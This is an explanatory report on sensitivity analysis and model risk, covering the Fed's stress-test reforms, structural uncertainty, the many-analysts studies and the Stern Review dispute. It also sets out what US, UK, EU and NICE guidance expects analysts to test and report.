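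Interest rates still fall in the 2026 scenario, though by less than in 2025. Gains on bonds and similar items add $42.6 billion to the banks' capital. The test is therefore informative about a recession with falling rates, but it reveals little about the combination that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. In its 2009 principles, the Basel Committee warned banks against relying only on a supervisor's common scenario, because it isn't tailored to each bank's weaknesses.

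The Federal Reserve concluded in its June announcement (2026) that large banks are "well positioned to weather a severe recession". The results support that conclusion only for the recession scenario and models the Fed used.

### Publishing the models and scenarios in advance

Normally, how far a bank's capital ratio falls in the test determines the size of its stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital it must hold. Banks have long complained that the Fed set this requirement with models they couldn't examine.

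The Federal Reserve Board announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would make its bank stress test more transparent and the resulting capital buffers less volatile. Banking groups sued the Board the same month, asking for more disclosure and a say in the rules. In October 2025, the Board proposed to publish its models and scenarios for public comment, and it released detailed documents on how it projects credit losses, trading losses and revenue.

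The case for publication is partly legal and partly technical. RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, who argues that capital requirements shouldn't be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". A bank that has to hold billions more in capital has a fair claim to know how the regulator calculated the figure. On the technical side, one supporter of the proposals, in a statement released by the Federal Reserve (2025), expected public feedback to improve the models and scenarios. Outsiders can't find a mistake in a model they haven't seen, and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed someone to point out that its default estimates were out of date.

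Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, is the main opponent. He objects that publishing the models and scenarios tells banks in advance what they will be tested on. In his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he recalled working at the Treasury when the government first used the tests in 2009.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, described how a bank could compare the Fed's predicted loss on each type of asset with its own estimate and buy more of the assets whose losses the Fed underestimates. It could also take out hedges that look good on the test date but that it couldn't keep in a real crisis. If many banks do the same, they end up holding the same assets, and an error in one model becomes a risk to the whole system. Barr also expects banks to put less effort into their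 own risk models, leaving a "model monoculture".

Before this proposal, a Federal Reserve notice had already recorded warnings that too much detail would let banks reverse-engineer the test. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that one speaker in the February debate acknowledged that releasing the scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets. But nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect. According to Barr, the Board accepted that gaming of the test would increase and did not try to quantify it.

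His second argument is that banks will want to object where a model overestimates their losses but not where it underestimates them. Even if each objection is correct, accepting them pushes capital requirements down. Academics and consumer groups could balance this with their own comments, though they have much less money at stake. A yearly round of consultation could also make the models slow to change. The experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac partly supports this concern, although one regulator's neglect doesn't show that public rules always become outdated.

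According to Barr's figures, the new credit, market and operational risk models that the Board proposed at the same time would have raised capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. One change removed regional differences from the mortgage model. Mortgage losses rise faster than house prices fall, because a borrower with plenty of equity can still sell and repay the loan. A national average hides the regions where prices fall furthest and losses are worst.

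The Board answered that changes to the revenue model would largely offset the lower losses. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the new revenue model relied on estimates from the banking industry. The revenue model deserves at least as much scrutiny as the loss models, given how much the 2026 result depends on revenue.

He also placed the proposed 2026 scenario at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests, while the Board described the final version as about as severe as the 2025 one. Output and house prices fall less than in the 2025 scenario, but commercial property and share prices fall more, so the figures alone don't show which scenario is more severe overall.

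The Board kept its existing loss models largely unchanged for 2026 while it considered comments, and in February it froze the capital buffers until 2027. The 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's capital requirement, so banks had less to gain from gaming the test. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the freeze left the buffers at outdated levels and was an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

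The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment on the scenarios and on major model changes every year. Each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. A news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that Barr cast the only vote against and that averaging starts in 2028, so that both results come from models that have been through public comment. The Board expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

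Averaging makes planning easier for banks, but it delays the response to bad news. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 points in one test and 4 points in the next, its buffer will reflect a fall of 3 points just when its position has worsened. Another new rule makes the tests harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count, so hedging against just one shock won't help much.

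FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set binding capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, takes a similar view in 鲍's report. He would use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and include rising interest rates or a run on deposits, without having to defend each one as the basis for a capital charge. However, a bad result would create less of an obligation to act.

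## Testing the structure of the model and the analyst's choices

So far the planners have changed the numbers in the profit formula but not the formula itself. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model rather than the values put into it, so the planners can't measure it by varying price, unit cost and volume.

For example, the formula treats price and volume as unrelated. Suppose instead that each 1% increase in the company's price reduces its sales volume by 3%, and each 1% cut raises it by 3%.

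| Price | Profit if volume stays at 100,000 | Profit if volume responds to price |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | −$100,000 | $110,000 |
| $50 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $55 | $900,000 | $390,000 |

A 10% price rise more than doubles profit in the original formula but lowers it slightly in the second version. Price had the longest bar in the tornado chart and the largest share of the variance, but both results assumed that price does not affect volume. The planners could have approximated this effect with a negative correlation between price and volume, but only if someone had already recognized that the two were linked.

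The second version can also be wrong. If the company cuts its price in response to a rival's cut, it may gain no customers. So the planners need one equation to decide whether to raise their price and another to prepare for a price war.

Propp, Vardavas and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Health, Income, and Employment Model (LHIEM)*, wanted to assess a US proposal under which people would borrow from the government to pay medical bills and repay according to their means. Federal and state officials widely use five large simulation models of health insurance, but none can handle payments that depend on a person's earlier spending and repayments. Varying every parameter would not have added this missing link, so none of the models was suited to forecasting the debt.

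The new model by Propp and colleagues tracks debt, but its income changes from year to year without regard to health. The team wanted to avoid unnecessary complexity and judged that such links usually add little. The omission could matter for a loan scheme, since a borrower who falls ill and stops working borrows more and repays less. Analysts could test this by adding the link and running the model again.

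### Trying other equations

When several equations are plausible, modellers can test the choice of equation much as they test an uncertain number, by varying it. To estimate how much water farmers take for irrigation, for example, a modeller first calculates how much water a reference crop, usually grass or alfalfa, loses to the air. About 50 equations exist for this step, and there is no agreement on which is best. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more.

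Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, included the choice of equation in their analysis by adding a trigger, an extra input whose random value decides which equation the model uses in each run. Forecasts of irrigation water then spanned a much wider range than with either popular equation alone. A modeller who had picked one equation and varied only its parameters would have reported far too narrow a range.

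Razavi and colleagues count structural choices, such as which equation to use, among the inputs that an analyst can vary. The analyst can represent that choice with a trigger, an input that selects the equation, and calculate a variance-based index for it, just as for price. If the index is large, better measurements of the other inputs won't narrow the forecast much until someone works out which equation to trust.

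A trigger can select only equations the analyst has listed, and the analyst has to decide how often to use each. Giving every equation equal odds can favor one idea. If 40 of the 50 equations were variants of the same idea, that idea would get 80% of the runs. Forecasters of AI progress face a similar choice when they decide whether to extend a trend along an exponential curve or one that levels off.

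### Whether more detail helps

Puy and colleagues found that more detailed models tend to give more uncertain forecasts, so adding a missing piece to a model may widen its range of forecasts. They used a generator that can produce more than two million artificial models with different shapes, numbers of inputs and interactions. The spread of the output tended to grow as they added inputs and, above all, as they allowed more inputs to interact at once. With few interactions, though, a large model could be about as uncertain as a small one.

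They suggest that modellers track two numbers each time they extend a model. One is how many inputs have a total index above 5%. The other is the largest number of inputs in any interaction needed to explain 99% of the variance.

In a model of leaking nuclear waste, the first number rose from 1 to 6 as the radioactive material moved from the waste through a protective buffer and the surrounding ground to people's drinking water. Uncertainty rose most between the buffer and the ground. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer rather than the dose people receive, which is what US rules usually limit. A limit at the buffer would be easier to defend with a model. But to choose a safe limit, regulators would still need some idea of how a leak turns into a dose, which brings back much of the uncertainty.

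A wider range doesn't mean a worse forecast. The analysis measured the spread of the models' results, not their accuracy, because no suitable data exist to check them. Often the uncertainty was there before the modeller added the detail. If the planners don't know whether a 1% price rise would reduce sales by 0% or 3%, profit at $55 could be anywhere from $390,000 to $900,000. The original formula gives $900,000 only because it assumes that price doesn't affect sales.

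Detail added to answer a question can make a model too uncertain to answer it. In tests by Puy and colleagues, adding vaccination to a simple epidemic model hardly changed the uncertainty. A third version, which compared vaccination strategies, was so uncertain in its later stages that the strategies' effects were hard to tell apart. The second version might therefore be better for planning a vaccination programme.

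### Comparing independent models

An analyst can test only the alternatives that someone has suggested. Comparing models built by separate teams can reveal others, because each team will have made choices that the rest never considered. It helps to run all the models on the same inputs first, because any disagreement must then come from their structure or from errors in the code. If each team then uses its own inputs, the extra spread shows how much the choice of inputs adds.

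Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two competent teams get $200,000 and $600,000 from the same inputs, the choice of model structure can change the estimate by at least that difference. Two teams that both get $400,000 may have made the same mistake, as the renewable-cost modellers did. None of the five health models tracked debt to the government, so all five would have missed any build-up of it.

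### One dataset and 29 teams

Analysts can reach different answers even with the same data and question. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, where these were available.

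Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and the other nine found no significant difference in either direction.

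| Method used by the team | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 |
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| Multilevel logistic regression, Bayesian | 1.31 | 1.09 to 1.57 |
| Bayesian clustering | 1.71 | 1.70 to 1.72 |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 |

The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The 2.93 estimate has an interval so wide that it is nearly useless, and 24 of the 29 estimates were between 1.02 and 1.48. The second and fourth rows are more worrying, because both teams reported very narrow intervals and the two intervals are far apart. A 95% interval allows for chance variation in the data if the team's method is right, but not for the possibility that another reasonable team would have used a different method.

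Many of the choices were about which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position or height, and the teams used 21 different combinations. Adjusting for club and league turned out to be a problem, because the dataset listed each player's club and league when the organisers collected it, but the red cards came from his whole career, often at other clubs. A team leader suspected that this adjustment had produced some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the 10 teams that had made it to rerun their models without club and league, and let them revise their final answers.

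Silberzahn and colleagues found that none of the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or the ratings teams gave each other's methods explained much of the variation, which suggests that the outlying results did not simply come from careless or biased analysts. The teams had also read comments on their methods before submitting their final analyses, which should have brought them closer together.

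In a larger study, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers again varied widely, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained after the researchers coded every decision they could identify.

Neither study was about forecasts. Forecasters may be able to settle some disagreements later by checking who was right. But they also normally have to choose the question, the dataset and the outcome, all of which the football study's organisers fixed. Teams asked to forecast next year's profit could easily start from different sales records.

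### Running every defensible analysis

Few organisations can recruit 29 teams, but one analyst can list every defensible choice, run all the combinations and report the whole set of results. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports this suggestion from the football researchers. The method is known as a multiverse analysis or a specification curve.

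The planners might forecast volume from five or ten years of sales, with or without the pandemic years, using a straight line, a constant growth rate or last year's figure. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 forecasts. If profit stays above the lender's $250,000 in all 12, the lender can stop arguing about those choices. If it falls below only in the four that use last year's figure, the remaining question is whether last year was typical.

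The teams that analysed the football data adjusted for 14 optional factors between them. Including or excluding each one gives 16,384 combinations, before the analyst chooses a type of regression. A computer could run them all, but many would make little sense, and someone has to decide which are defensible. Including the flawed club data would double the number of results without adding any information.

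For the same reason, the share of combinations that support a conclusion isn't the probability that it's true. Four failures out of 12 don't mean that the company has a one-in-three chance of missing the lender's limit, because the forecasts aren't equally credible and may all share an error in the sales records.

### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the UK government, estimated in 2006 that unchecked climate change would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of global output every year, and perhaps 20% or more. It put the cost of avoiding the worst effects at about 1% of output a year. Stern's team ran its model many times with random values for uncertain scientific and economic inputs, but in the main results it fixed the inputs that determine how much weight future losses get today.

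Economists usually combine those inputs in a discount rate:

discount rate = δ + η × g

The pure rate of time preference, δ, is how much less a year's delay makes people's welfare count, simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The elasticity, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, those and three other combinations give these values for $1 million of damage that occurs in 100 years:

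| δ | η | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that the case for sharp and immediate cuts in emissions depended decisively on the near-zero time discount rate (δ) and the choice of utility function, which sets η. He thought the conclusion would not hold under assumptions closer to actual interest rates. Better climate data can't resolve this disagreement, because Stern's case for a low δ was the ethical one that people shouldn't count for less because they are born later.

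In the *Technical Annex to Postscript* (online edition, 2014), Stern responded to critics' comments on the modelling and acknowledged that his damage estimates were higher than many others. His team also tested how the estimates changed when it raised the components of the discount rate.

Other critics went beyond discounting. *The Stern Review: A deconstruction* used a simple model, calibrated to reproduce the Review's damage estimates, and changed one assumption at a time. Some of these changes cut the estimated damage by as much as 84%. The results were also extremely sensitive to the assumption that each region would stay as vulnerable to climate change as it is now, however much it adapted. This assumption is part of the model's structure, so an analyst who varied only the discount rate could miss its effect.

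An 84% cut would reduce a loss of 5% of output to 0.8%, which is less than the Review's estimate of the cost of action, but it would reduce a loss of 20% to 3.2%, which is still well above that estimate. Whether the test could overturn the Review's conclusion therefore depends on which of the Review's damage estimates the reader starts from.

Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued in 2010 that none of this sensitivity analysis had helped, because both sides had changed inputs one at a time. In the discounting example, the reductions from raising δ and η separately add up to $365,000, but raising both together gives a reduction of only $231,000. Stern's analysis also looked like a defence, because he turned to it after others had contested his results.

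A global analysis would have shown the full range better, but it probably wouldn't have ended the dispute. To include δ in a simulation, the analyst has to give it a probability distribution, and it's unclear what a 50% chance that future people matter less would mean. It would be more useful to report separate results for each ethical view, along with a switching value, which readers can agree on even if they disagree about ethics. For example, spending $50,000 today to prevent the $1 million of damage would be worthwhile at any discount rate below about 3%.

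### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing extends the test to a model's purpose, framing and unstated assumptions. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) set out seven rules, paraphrased here.

| Rule | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|
| Watch for mathematics used as rhetoric | Is the model more elaborate than the evidence justifies, so that its size puts people off criticising it? |
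| Hunt for assumptions | What did the modellers take for granted or forget they had assumed? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Has anyone played down the uncertainty to make the forecast look precise, or exaggerated it to discredit the forecast? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions early | Did the modellers test them before critics did? |
| Be transparent | Can outsiders obtain the model and understand it? |
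| Do the right sums | Does the model address the right question, and whose losses does it leave out? |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Did the analysts vary the uncertain inputs together? |

Some of these checks need only arithmetic. One study of how to feed the world in 2050 forecast that better farming and diets would free 438 million hectares of cultivated land, but gave no range. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that estimates of the area cultivated today are uncertain by around 1,000 million hectares, more than twice the forecast saving. The study also assumed that crop yields would keep rising steadily for decades, despite soil erosion and diminishing returns.

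Other checks depend on values. The OECD's PISA tests rank countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds, and politicians have used the scores to forecast economic growth. An auditor can ask for each rank to be given as a range that reflects its uncertainty, since a country might plausibly be anywhere from 5th to 20th. The auditor can also object that the tests reflect a view of education as mainly a way to make the economy grow, but no calculation can show whether that objection is right.

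The checklist's main weakness is that it has no pass mark, and Lo Piano and colleagues accept that its rules overlap. Two auditors could apply all seven to the same model and disagree about whether it is too elaborate or answers the wrong question. An auditor who dislikes a forecast can always find an assumption to attack. Auditors can also misjudge modellers' motives. In *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a PLOS blog post, a researcher replied to critics who had suggested that scientists understate uncertainty for political reasons. The researcher pointed out that a partial analysis may instead reflect a lack of computing power, time or statistical expertise, and that accusations won't persuade modellers to widen their ranges.

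Ordinary sensitivity analysis rests on judgement too, since someone has to choose the inputs, the ranges and the method. An audit at least makes more of those choices visible. It is most convincing when the auditor names a specific alternative that the modellers can run. For example, if the lender's auditor objects that the profit formula ignores how customers respond to price, the planners can quickly add that response and report the new figure. They would need a different model to answer the objection that they have forecast only one year of profit for a five-year loan.

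## What supervisors and public bodies expect to see reported

How thoroughly analysts test a forecast often depends on who will read it. Banks submit their forecasts to supervisors, government departments to the finance ministry, and drug companies to the agency that decides whether a health service should pay for their drugs. These readers have published their expectations, which differ most on whether analysts should vary inputs together, whether they should look for switching values, and what happens if they do neither.

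### The US bank guidance of 2011

From April 2011 until April 2026, US bank supervisors used guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, with only technical changes, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

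The guidance recommended sensitivity analysis "where appropriate to the particular model". For a model that forecasts loan losses from unemployment and house prices, a bank would raise unemployment slightly, say from 5% to 5.1%, and check that the forecast moved about as much as expected. It would then raise unemployment and lower house prices together to look for unexpected interactions. It would also try extreme values, perhaps 15% unemployment.

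Managers needed a plan for using the results. If the tests showed that a model might be inaccurate or unstable in some conditions, managers were to consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. The bank was also expected to repeat the tests periodically once the model was in use. The FDIC text also recommends including ranges in reports to decision makers.

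In this guidance, the supervisors also wanted banks to define and measure any margin of caution they claimed, and suggested sensitivity analysis as one way to demonstrate it. Planning for a loss from the worst 5% of cases does not necessarily make up for a rough model, because even that figure may be too low if the bank has misjudged the whole distribution of losses.

### What the 2026 replacement leaves out

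The three agencies replaced this text on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the old title but doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, stress testing or extreme input values. The closest passage lists "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies" among the activities that testing "may include". At least one online summary still names sensitivity analysis among the tests in the new guidance, so the original is worth checking.

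Comparing alternative assumptions can be a very limited form of sensitivity analysis. The company's planners could run the profit formula once with a price of $45 and once with sales of 80,000 units, but they would not learn that the two changes together reduce profit by $100,000 less than the sum of their separate effects. The 2011 text pointed banks towards changing inputs together, which would reveal the difference.

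Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, lists other deletions, including much of the detail on developing, validating and monitoring models, and the expectation that banks review their models every year. Sound practice under the new text still includes documenting the main assumptions, comparing forecasts with outcomes and having independent experts challenge the model.

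The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC generally applied the old guidance to banks with at least $1 billion. They also left out generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans for a request for information on how banks use AI.

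The change in status may matter more than the missing tests. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". But a footnote lets supervisors still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a supervisor can't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but could act if the bank made dangerous lending decisions with a poorly tested model.

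SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, though critics complained that examiners enforced it like a set of requirements. In its legal opinion *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The opinion was about this procedure and did not settle whether a bank had to carry out any particular test.

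### For and against the lighter text

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in 2025. A common complaint was that the guidance created work out of proportion to the risk. According to KPMG's *From Compliance to Value*, banks assigned validation staff to low-risk models and designed some tests just to meet sensitivity and stability requirements. KPMG sells advice on adapting to the new guidance, so it has an interest in making the old guidance look outdated. But the complaint is plausible, because a model that schedules cashiers doesn't need the same testing as one that determines how much a bank sets aside for bad loans. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

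The text of the 2011 guidance already let banks adapt the tests to the model and do less where models mattered less. But if examiners and banks applied the guidance rigidly anyway, adding more exceptions might have changed little, and removing the threat of criticism was a more direct remedy.

Some of the people who run these tests wanted to keep the old guidance. Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with the trade group and wanted consistent supervision and audit. The guidance gave their departments much of their authority, so they too have an interest in the outcome. They also have to persuade business managers to accept unwelcome test results. According to the 2011 text, model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Voluntary tests are therefore most likely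 to be missing where a forecast is too favorable.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that banks' models underestimated correlations before 2008, and blames part of the losses on weak oversight of those models. The article is mainly about AI, and accepts that the old guidance suited AI badly, but its account of 2008 also applies to ordinary models. Changing several inputs together is one of the few routine tests that could have shown how much the forecasts depended on those correlations.

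ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* notes that the added flexibility makes it more important for a bank to be able to explain and defend its choices. Careful banks will probably keep most of their tests for that reason, and the change will matter mainly at banks that tested only because supervisors asked. The effect will take time to see, since flaws in a badly tested model can go unnoticed for years while the economy is growing.

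A basic joint test needs only a few extra runs, so for important models, skipping it seems to save little work relative to the risk. The agencies could have kept expecting this test for important models and dropped the expectation for the rest.

### The Bank of England's principles

British supervisors still expect to see sensitivity analysis, and at several stages. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out this expectation in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which was published in 2023 and took effect in May 2024.

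Developers use sensitivity analysis to find the limits within which a model performs acceptably, and they explain to users how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Independent reviewers then check this analysis to confirm how much the key assumptions and the choice of variables affect the result. Once the model is in use, sensitivity tests are part of regular monitoring. Where feasible, the bank also checks for structural uncertainty by comparing the model with "challenger" models, which may rest on a different theory.

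The PRA calls the limits "operating boundaries". They are set by the data used to estimate the model, including both the range of each input and how the inputs varied together. If the company's records contain prices as low as $45 and unit costs as high as $41.80, but never in the same year, a forecast for a year with both could be outside the boundaries even though each value is within its historical range. The PRA treats any forecast outside the boundaries as carrying more model risk.

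SS1/23 calls for tests with plausible scenarios, including changes in the economy and in the bank's own customers and products. Such scenarios normally change several inputs together, although SS1/23 doesn't explicitly call for changing several inputs at once in a sensitivity analysis.

Banks should also report results with and without any adjustment managers make by judgment. If a model forecasts losses of £80 million and managers add £30 million for a risk it leaves out, the board should see both £80 million and £110 million. Otherwise the board can't tell how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from the managers.

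The principles in SS1/23 apply to banks, building societies and some large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These firms assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, plan how to fix any shortcomings and make a senior manager accountable. They don't routinely send the assessments to the PRA but must be able to produce them on request. The principles are not law, but the PRA expects firms to meet them, whereas the US agencies have promised not to criticise banks that ignore their own guidance.

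In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority amended SS1/23 to explain that the statement's expectations are not conditions for permission to use an internal model (*Appendices to LIAF01/26*, 2026). A newly approved firm still has 12 months to comply. The amendment did not change what SS1/23 requires on sensitivity analysis.

Under the other amendment, banks with approved internal models now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead of an older statement, SS3/18. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), describes this as removing a duplicate requirement, while Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, calls it a genuine tightening. SS1/23 already covered all types of model, which supports the PRA's description, but a bank that had checked its stress-test models only against SS3/18 will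 have more to do.

### Public spending in the UK

The UK Treasury's Green Book sets out how officials should appraise proposals for spending, taxes and regulation. Under the 2022 edition, an appraisal should test how the expected result changes with the key inputs and identify switching values. A 2025 Treasury review promised a shorter edition for 2026, but it concentrated on problems other than sensitivity analysis, such as regional fairness and too much reliance on benefit-cost ratios.

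Suppose a department wants an office building that would cost £40 million and bring benefits worth £48 million, both in today's money. The switching value for cost is £48 million, a 20% overrun. The Treasury also wants officials to add an allowance for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays, which would reduce that margin.

For standard buildings, the Treasury's supplementary guidance has an upper allowance of 24% on capital cost, based on a 2002 study of large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Officials start there and reduce the allowance as they show they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. Adding 24% raises the cost to £49.6 million, so the project fails by £1.6 million. If officials have good evidence for reducing the allowance to 10%, the cost is £44 million and the project passes, with room for a further overrun of about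 9%.

Public projects have mostly cost more than planned, but a symmetrical range of £32 million to £48 million implies that a large saving is as likely as a large overrun. The allowance corrects for this. The percentages are old, though, and the preferred approach in the 2022 edition is for departments to use their own record of past projects where they have one. The edition also describes Monte Carlo simulation and decision trees for more complex risks.

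A companion guide, the Aqua Book, covers the quality of government analysis. The Treasury published the first edition in 2015, following a failure at the Department for Transport. In 2012 the department had to cancel its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in how it had assessed the bids. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million at least.

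Officials made one error in calculating the financial backing that each bidder had to provide in case revenue fell short. They calculated the amounts in constant prices, without inflation, but treated them as actual future sums, so the amounts were too low. Sensitivity analysis would probably not have revealed this, just as it would not reveal the forgotten licence fee in the profit forecast. An independent reviewer who checked the units could have found it.

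The 2015 edition of the Aqua Book therefore gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analysts who do it and the person who checks its quality. Analysts should explain the remaining uncertainty and the limits of their work along with the result, and should test in proportion to what is at stake. The book thus covers more kinds of errors than a sensitivity test can find, but it leaves more of the choice of method to the analysts.

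### When a US regulation needs a probability analysis

In the United States, Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should estimate the costs and benefits of planned regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, issued it in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 version, which applies again.

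Under that version, the amount of analysis increases with the stakes. Agencies should always disclose the main assumptions and uncertainties. A numerical sensitivity analysis then shows how the results change with plausible changes in assumptions, data and methods. Agencies usually change one assumption at a time, but they can also vary several together. They can use the analysis to find switching values, which OMB calls "switch points".

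For a rule with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, the agency must present a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty, using probability distributions for the important inputs, for example in a Monte Carlo simulation. For rules with effects between $100 million and $1 billion, OMB wants more rigorous methods as the consequences grow but doesn't require a formal probability analysis.

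A dollar threshold is easy to apply but can direct analysis to the wrong rules. An agency must do a probability analysis for a $2 billion rule with benefits ten times its costs, even though the analysis is very unlikely to change the decision. It doesn't have to do one for a $300 million rule whose benefits barely exceed its costs, where small changes in the inputs could reverse the result. Calculating switching values first would show which rule needs more work.

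The 2003 version also includes a small sensitivity test, because agencies report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. Suppose a rule costs $300,000 now and prevents $1 million of damage in 30 years. At 3%, the benefit is worth about $412,000 today and the rule passes. At 7%, it is worth about $131,000 and the rule fails. The switching value is about 4.1%. The 2023 version used a main rate of 2%, at which the benefit is worth $552,000, so the main result alone would not have shown how much depended on the rate.

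OMB can send a rule back if it finds the analysis inadequate. This gives agencies a reason to follow the circular, but an outside group can't win a lawsuit merely by showing that an agency departed from it.

### The European Commission's toolbox

The European Commission assesses the likely effects of major proposals before it adopts them. The 2023 edition of its *Better Regulation Toolbox* includes a tool on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for the officials who write these impact assessments. They should examine the effect of each key input alone and how the inputs interact. The toolbox also recommends sensitivity auditing. Saltelli, one of the method's main developers, worked for many years at the Commission's research centre.

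Officials describe their models, assumptions and limitations in an annex to the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the assessment, and a proposal normally needs the Board's approval to go ahead. The Board therefore has more practical influence than the toolbox, which is advice to staff.

The Commission can also skip the impact assessment when it considers a proposal urgent, in which case the detailed advice on sensitivity analysis makes no difference. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals.

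### Health economics

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new treatments are good enough value for the National Health Service in England. It compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it brings, usually over many years. Companies submit a model that forecasts both, and NICE's 2022 manual for health technology evaluations explains how to test it.

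NICE generally wants the main estimate to be the average over all the runs of a probabilistic analysis. Unless the model is linear, this average can differ considerably from the result of a single run with every input set to its average.

Suppose a drug costs £6,000 a year and patients stop taking it at a constant yearly rate. The average length of treatment in years is 1 divided by that rate. The company thinks rates of 10% and 30% are equally likely. If it runs the model once with the average rate of 20%, treatment lasts 5 years and costs £30,000. But a rate of 10% means 10 years and £60,000, while 30% means about 3.3 years and £20,000. The average of those two costs is £40,000, a third more than the result of the single run.

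NICE's manual still includes tests of one input at a time because they help explain what drives the model. NICE warns that they become less helpful for showing the combined uncertainty as the number of inputs grows. Companies should base their probability distributions on the available evidence and state their assumptions about correlations. They should also run alternative scenarios where the model's structure is in doubt.

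NICE can't compel a company to do any of this, but a committee that finds the evidence too uncertain can turn the treatment down. If the committee recommends the treatment, the health service normally has to make it available within three months, so companies have a strong commercial reason to follow the manual.

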